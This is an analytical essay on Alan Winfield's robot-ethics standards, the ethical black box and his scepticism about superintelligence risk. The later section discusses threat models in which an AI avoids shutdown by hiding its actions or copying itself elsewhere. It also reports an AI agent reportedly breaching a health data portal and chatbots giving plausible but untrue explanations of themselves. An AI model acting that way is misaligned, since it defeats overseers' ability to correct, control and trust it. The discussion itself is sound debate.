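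Even the full results reveal little about safety. The bear's manual warns parents about addiction, deception and over-trust, which helps the bear reach level 1 for users, but it would still reach level 1 if every child who owned one became addicted. The group proposes combining the two standards, using an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency a product needs. That makes sense, but a good IEEE 7001 result is then only as reassuring as the risk assessment behind it.

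### The ethical black box

In 2021 the bear could hardly have scored higher than 2 for accident investigators, because level 3 requires a standard log format and robots in general had none. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford had proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of such a format in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

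The box stores the robot's sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors, the motors' actual movements, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data go only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft also requires a record of the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which would put the fifth principle of 2011 into practice.

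But nearly everything an investigator would want is optional. In the draft's operating records, the required fields are basic items such as the robot's clock time and a checksum. Fields for motors, sensors, decisions and reasons are optional, presumably because robots differ so much. A maker could therefore follow the format and record almost nothing useful to an investigator.

Accident investigators would be the main readers of the data, though designers could also use it to fix faults. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), part of the five-year research project RoboTIPS, sets out how an investigation should work. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Their purpose is to learn. The paper's model is aviation, where nobody may use the information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

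Elsewhere, Winfield separates learning from blame less sharply. The 2022 paper describes the black box as essential for establishing accountability and responsibility, and IEEE 7001 lists lawyers among the people who need to interpret investigators' findings. The draft format would let a company record as little as possible, which it has a reason to do if it expects its logs to be used in court.

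The 2020 paper illustrates the method with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her care robot fails to call for help. Witnesses can say that she climbed on a chair and that the robot was later wandering about, but only the log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking it to the sensors in her flat. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, probably to someone who did not understand the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend a backup connection and alerts that go to an engineer instead of to Rose. The Oxford Sparks podcast *Should all robots have an ethical black box?* presents the idea as a radio play called "The Case of the Fall".

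The team then staged accidents with real robots and volunteers. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe one staged in February 2024 in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

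Two investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and then read the log, which held 12 values for each second. All 12 had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence, and correctly, that the exoskeleton had lost power; the organisers had disconnected it. They were much less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that he had not, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

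The log was useful because it supported Paul's account over his manager's, but it was less clear than the paper first suggests. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal because a row of zeros could also mean that the black box had failed. The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a visualisation tool, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 would provide. The trial was also not an independent test, because the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework and no second team tried to solve the case without the log.

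Investigators also need to know that an accident has happened. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to get statistics even on industrial robots. They knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the national press reported it. In February 2025, Winfield and his Oxford colleague Pericle Salvini presented RoboTIPS in Paris at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Winfield was especially pleased that the conference's closing ten-point call to action included mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for. That June he told his Swindon audience that the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from press reports, almost certainly shows only "the tip of the iceberg". Mandatory reporting would fill that gap better than another voluntary standard, but a conference can only ask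 lawmakers to require it.

### Are voluntary standards enough?

Winfield calls standards a "trust technology" and argues that without ethical standards, people will not widely accept robots. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), he concedes that most standards are voluntary and suggests four ways they might still be adopted. Licensing authorities could make them compulsory for safety-critical systems. Companies could use compliance to attract ethical customers. Professional bodies could press their members to follow them, and governments could require their suppliers to comply.

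Licensing and government contracts are the most promising ways to get the standards used, because they would also affect companies that do not care about ethics. IEEE 7001 suits both, since a regulator or buyer can name the levels it wants. BS 8611 is harder to use this way because it is guidance, and its foreword rules out claims of compliance. A company therefore can't advertise that it complies, and a buyer can't ask for a certificate.

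It also means there are no certificates to count, so it is hard to tell how many companies use BS 8611. The teddy bear and the hospital vacuum cleaner are both imaginary, so they show how the standards work but not whether manufacturers want them. IEEE has ratified its draft, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, and BSI has revised its guide, but neither step is evidence of commercial or legal use. Winfield is still working on standards, and his UWE Bristol biography mentions a new BSI standard on sustainable robotics.

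Even wide adoption might not be enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or remedy harm. Some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement. The report proposes making information public so that governments, journalists, researchers and campaigners can act on it. By that test, a black box would achieve little if only the manufacturer could read it.

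In 2023 Winfield called on AI companies to use these standards, but they are harder to apply to large language models. The 2021 paper already recognised that neural networks are difficult to explain, and Winfield and his co-authors debated whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behaviour. Similarly, the teddy bear's log could include every word that the child and the chatbot said, and investigators might still not know why the chatbot gave a harmful reply.

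The draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action. A chatbot can easily answer "why did you just do that?" with a plausible story that has little to do with the real cause, and this definition should rule out such answers. But an assessor would need some way to check, and confirming that a robot's answers are true is much harder than confirming that it has a "why" button. Winfield and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. They still think systems that learn are worth assessing, especially if the result exposes how little anyone can explain about them.

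## Is he right that superintelligence is not the risk to worry about?

Winfield wants AI companies to use these standards because their products already harm people. For more than a decade he has also argued that worrying about superintelligence distracts from such harm. He is right that the harm is real, and it is still an open question whether self-improving AI would slow down as he expects. But he believed AI would stay narrow, and it has not. He also gives no reason, in his fullest account, to think that people would switch off a dangerous system in time.

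### What he has said since 2014

Winfield first took the argument to a wide audience in the Guardian, where *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014) rejected the idea that ever-cleverer machines would overwhelm humanity. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014) added that needless worry about the singularity takes "our eyes off other risks", such as climate change and bioterrorism. In 2017 he talked to the broadcaster Jim al-Khalili, and Metacast's *Alan Winfield on robot ethics* (2017) sums up his view that robots will not take over the world, "at least not any time soon".

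Winfield (2019) made a more careful version of this argument than any of his others two years later, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, where he called the risk improbable but "not impossible". He thought people should be a little worried, or at least "cautious and prepared", and suggested that AI research might need ethical approval, as research on human subjects does.

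In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked companies to suspend the training of powerful AI systems. In *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, an interview with his university, UWE Bristol, he said he was very worried about fake text, audio and video, and about the carbon emissions of large models. He was not worried that the systems were becoming more intelligent than humans, because they had "no understanding whatsoever" of what they produced. Signing the letter was consistent with these views, because he wanted to draw attention to the dangers and a pause would also have given regulators time to deal with fakes and emissions.

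By June 2025 Winfield had dropped the qualifications. "Is there an existential threat from AI itself? No," he told his audience in Swindon, adding that he feared human stupidity much more. His notes repeat whole passages of the 2019 essay about singularity enthusiasts and doomsayers, but leave out the essay's argument for why the risk was small.

### Five ifs

That argument is a chain. Winfield held that AI would threaten humanity only if all of these things happened:

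1. People build human-equivalent AI.
2. The AI gains a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself into superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

He gave no probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 80% a step it is about 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Because each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, the fifth depends on how easily people could switch off a superintelligence that was already taking resources. Picturing a present-day chatbot instead would make the chain look safer than it is.

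Winfield wrote that each "if" needs "detailed consideration", but he considered only the first three. On the first, he argued that human intelligence has several forms, depends on having a body, and takes years of development and nurture. He wrote that more computing power would not be enough, just as 150,000 tons of marble would not be enough to build a cathedral without a design and skilled builders. On the second, he argued that an AI as clever as most people could not redesign itself, because it would need everything its design team knew, plus insights the team had missed. On the third, he thought it more logical to suppose that each gain in intelligence would be harder than the last, which would slow further progress.

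The second step may not be necessary. Nobody fully understands how large language models produce their answers, yet companies keep making better ones. People could continue to do so with help from AI, and together they could reach superintelligence without any machine that fully understood itself. The third step would then not depend on one AI working alone.

Small versions of the fourth step have already happened. Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, interviewed the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who worries that capable systems may pursue their assigned goals by cheating, hacking or obtaining credentials. Shao mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June 2026. The breach was far from a threat to civilisation, but it required neither malice nor superintelligence.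 Shadbolt's position is close to Winfield's in 2019. Shadbolt does not focus mainly on existential risk, but he wants researchers to keep studying AI that builds better versions of itself.

A system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. A very capable one might hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere, or act before anyone noticed. A company can pull the plug on computers it controls if somebody spots the problem and gives the order, but that would not stop a copy running on someone else's machines.

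Even if Winfield's chain did make the risk improbable, it could still be worth worrying about. A 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths, more than would be expected from most of the risks he prefers to discuss. In his own work on ethical risk assessment, he considers both the severity and the likelihood of a harm, but in the chain he considers only likelihood.

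### Faster than light

Winfield objects to that kind of arithmetic because anyone can invent a catastrophe, give it a small probability and demand that it come first. He calls the mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means giving one possibility out of a great many serious attention before there is evidence to single it out. A doctor would make the same mistake by treating a patient for a rare tropical disease on the evidence of a headache alone.

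In 2014 he used faster-than-light travel as an illustration. Suppose someone asks you to imagine that we invent it within a century, then describes the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. You might want to stop the research at once and forget about climate change, although nobody has given you any reason to expect the invention. In 2019 he wrote that the gap between existing AI and general intelligence was as wide as the one between current spaceflight and faster-than-light travel. He thought it might be even wider, because physicists at least have candidate designs consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a general theory of intelligence.

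The principle is sound, but the comparison was weak even then. Human beings are working examples of general intelligence, whereas nobody has ever seen a spacecraft travel faster than light. Building a mind also doesn't require a theory of minds. Natural evolution produced minds without one, and Winfield himself wrote that artificial evolution was attractive because it "sidesteps the troublesome problem" of understanding how intelligence works.

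He also had some of the evidence that he thought was missing. His essay cites a survey in which AI experts' median forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI arriving in the 2040s. He disagreed, and predicted that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a later survey of 2,778 researchers put the chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 50% by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Such a large shift suggests that the forecasts are unreliable, and researchers may overrate their own field. Still, the forecasts are some reason to take the possibility seriously, and physicists would be very unlikely to give faster-than-light travel even odds by 2047.

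### The energy cost of evolving a mind

One of Winfield's arguments against the singularity is quantitative. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if artificial evolution produced an AI, people could soon improve the process and evolve something better. Winfield replied in a 2014 conference paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, that the energy cost would probably be prohibitive.

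Artificial evolution creates a population of simulated creatures, tests how well each performs, breeds from the best and repeats. Winfield writes the total energy as

E = gpe

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. His starting point is a simple robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons. Evolving it might take 100 individuals and 1,000 generations, which a good PC could get through in ten hours for about 9,000 kilojoules. That makes 100,000 tests at 90 joules each.

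In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) estimates the energy needed for a creature with as many neurons and synapses as a human at 0.1 exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules). He then multiplies by a million to cover generations, population, other species that would have to evolve alongside, and failed runs, which gives 100,000 EJ. The world used about 539 EJ in 2010, so evolving one human-equivalent AI would take all the energy the world uses in nearly 200 years at that rate.

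The factor of a million is a guess, and he says it is an optimistic one. It allows the human-scale project only ten times as many tests as the 100,000 the simple robot needed. The 0.1 EJ is harder to justify. In the conference paper, he estimates that simulating a brain of human complexity would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as simulating a nematode worm's, which he treats as roughly comparable to the simple robot's. Multiplying 90 joules by those factors gives 0.0000009 to 0.00009 EJ, about 1,000 to 100,000 times less than 0.1 EJ.

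Winfield attributes the difference to testing, because a more complex creature would take longer to test. That is reasonable, although he does not show how much longer. If the simple robot's test covered one minute of simulated life, the difference would allow the human-scale creature between 18 hours and 11 weeks, whereas a human child needs years. But the headline figure of 200 years depends on this unexplained step. Without it, the same calculation gives between 15 hours and two months of world energy use, which is still a huge amount for one experiment but not obviously impossible.

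The paper also estimates how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. For an upper bound, Winfield adds up all the solar energy that living things have captured, about 5.7 trillion EJ. For a lower bound, he follows seven stages of human ancestry back to single-celled organisms and multiplies each population by its number of generations and its food energy. He gets about 8,000 EJ, but a conversion error makes the total for every stage ten times too high. The correct result from his figures is about 790 EJ. The error does not affect the 200-year estimate, which he worked out separately.

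The more serious limitation is that nobody built today's AI this way. Developers train a neural network by measuring its errors on examples, calculating how to adjust each connection to reduce them, and repeating the process many times. They do not have to test and discard a million complete minds. Winfield was drawn to evolution because it does not require developers to understand how intelligence works. Training does not require that either, and it uses vastly less energy. A data centre drawing a gigawatt continuously for a year would use about 0.03 EJ, and his estimate for evolution is about three million times that. He may well be right that evolving a mind from scratch would take an impractical amount of energy, but that rules out only one way of building one.

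### The egg sandwich and the harms of today

Energy use is also the first present-day harm Winfield described in Swindon. He began with the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He said Lee burned about 170 kilocalories in two hours, the energy in an egg sandwich, "or about 1 Watt". AlphaGo reportedly drew 50,000 watts. Winfield had also written in the 2019 essay that AlphaGo used about 50,000 times more energy than Lee.

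The conversion to watts is wrong. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules, so Lee used about 711,000 joules in 7,200 seconds, which is 99 watts. On Winfield's figures AlphaGo used about 500 times as much energy as Lee, not 50,000 times. That is still a striking difference, and as he pointed out, it leaves out the energy used to train the program. (It leaves out Lee's years of practice too.)

His other examples do not depend on this sum or on a chain of ifs. He cited a 2019 estimate that optimising the biggest language model of the time emitted five times as much carbon as a car over its lifetime, including manufacture. He described content moderators who watch violence and abuse for a typical $28,800 a year, on behalf of companies such as Facebook, where average salaries exceed $250,000. He also talked about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a chatbot, and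 about criminals who phone parents with a fake recording of a kidnapped daughter.

These harms justify the rules he wants, but they do not show that a larger danger is unreal. He offers no evidence that concern about superintelligence takes effort away from addressing these harms, and the 2023 letter gave him a chance to publicise his own concerns alongside people with very different ones. Some of his proposals would help with both kinds of risk. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, would cover an agent that broke into a government system as well as a chatbot that harmed a child.

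His two points about energy are also in some tension. In 2014 he expected the cost of the energy needed to hold back human-equivalent AI, at least by the evolutionary route. In Swindon he passed on a prediction by the AI scholar Kate Crawford that training generative AI would soon use more energy than Japan. If companies are willing to pay for energy on anything like that scale, its cost is a weaker barrier than he hoped.

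### His predictions at the end of 2026

In 2019 Winfield argued that human-equivalent AI was far away, mainly because existing systems were "very good at doing just one thing". Learning something and then applying it to completely different problems remained "an elusive goal". That is no longer a fair description. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics in a single day in October 2026. The model had fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 results were counterexamples, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

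djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. In a few months, AIs and people with heavy AI help solved dozens of them. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. Philosophers can still argue about whether such systems understand mathematics. But when Winfield said in 2023 that AI had no understanding of its outputs, he was giving a reason not to worry about its becoming more intelligent than people. Whatever these systems lack, it has not stopped them from beating people at some of the hardest intellectual work there is.

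They are still not human-equivalent in his sense, which includes emotional intelligence, a body and the ability to learn as a toddler does by playing with wooden blocks. Mathematics tests none of these, so his prediction about robots in 2029 could still come true. But that would be less reassuring than he intended, because an AI does not need to be human-equivalent in this sense to help design its successor.

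His idea of a brake on self-improvement is harder to judge. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's better models and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI systems now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

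Faster releases do not show that each gain in intelligence is getting easier, because AI may be doing more of the work while the remaining problems get harder, as Winfield expected. But if people are now the main bottleneck, progress could speed up once AI needs less of their help. Even without a sudden explosion in intelligence, steady progress could still lead to superintelligence.

Winfield made nearly all his arguments before these results. Even his podcast interview on Robohub in March 2026 came months before the wave of mathematical proofs. It is not clear whether he has since reconsidered, as he once did about ethical robots.
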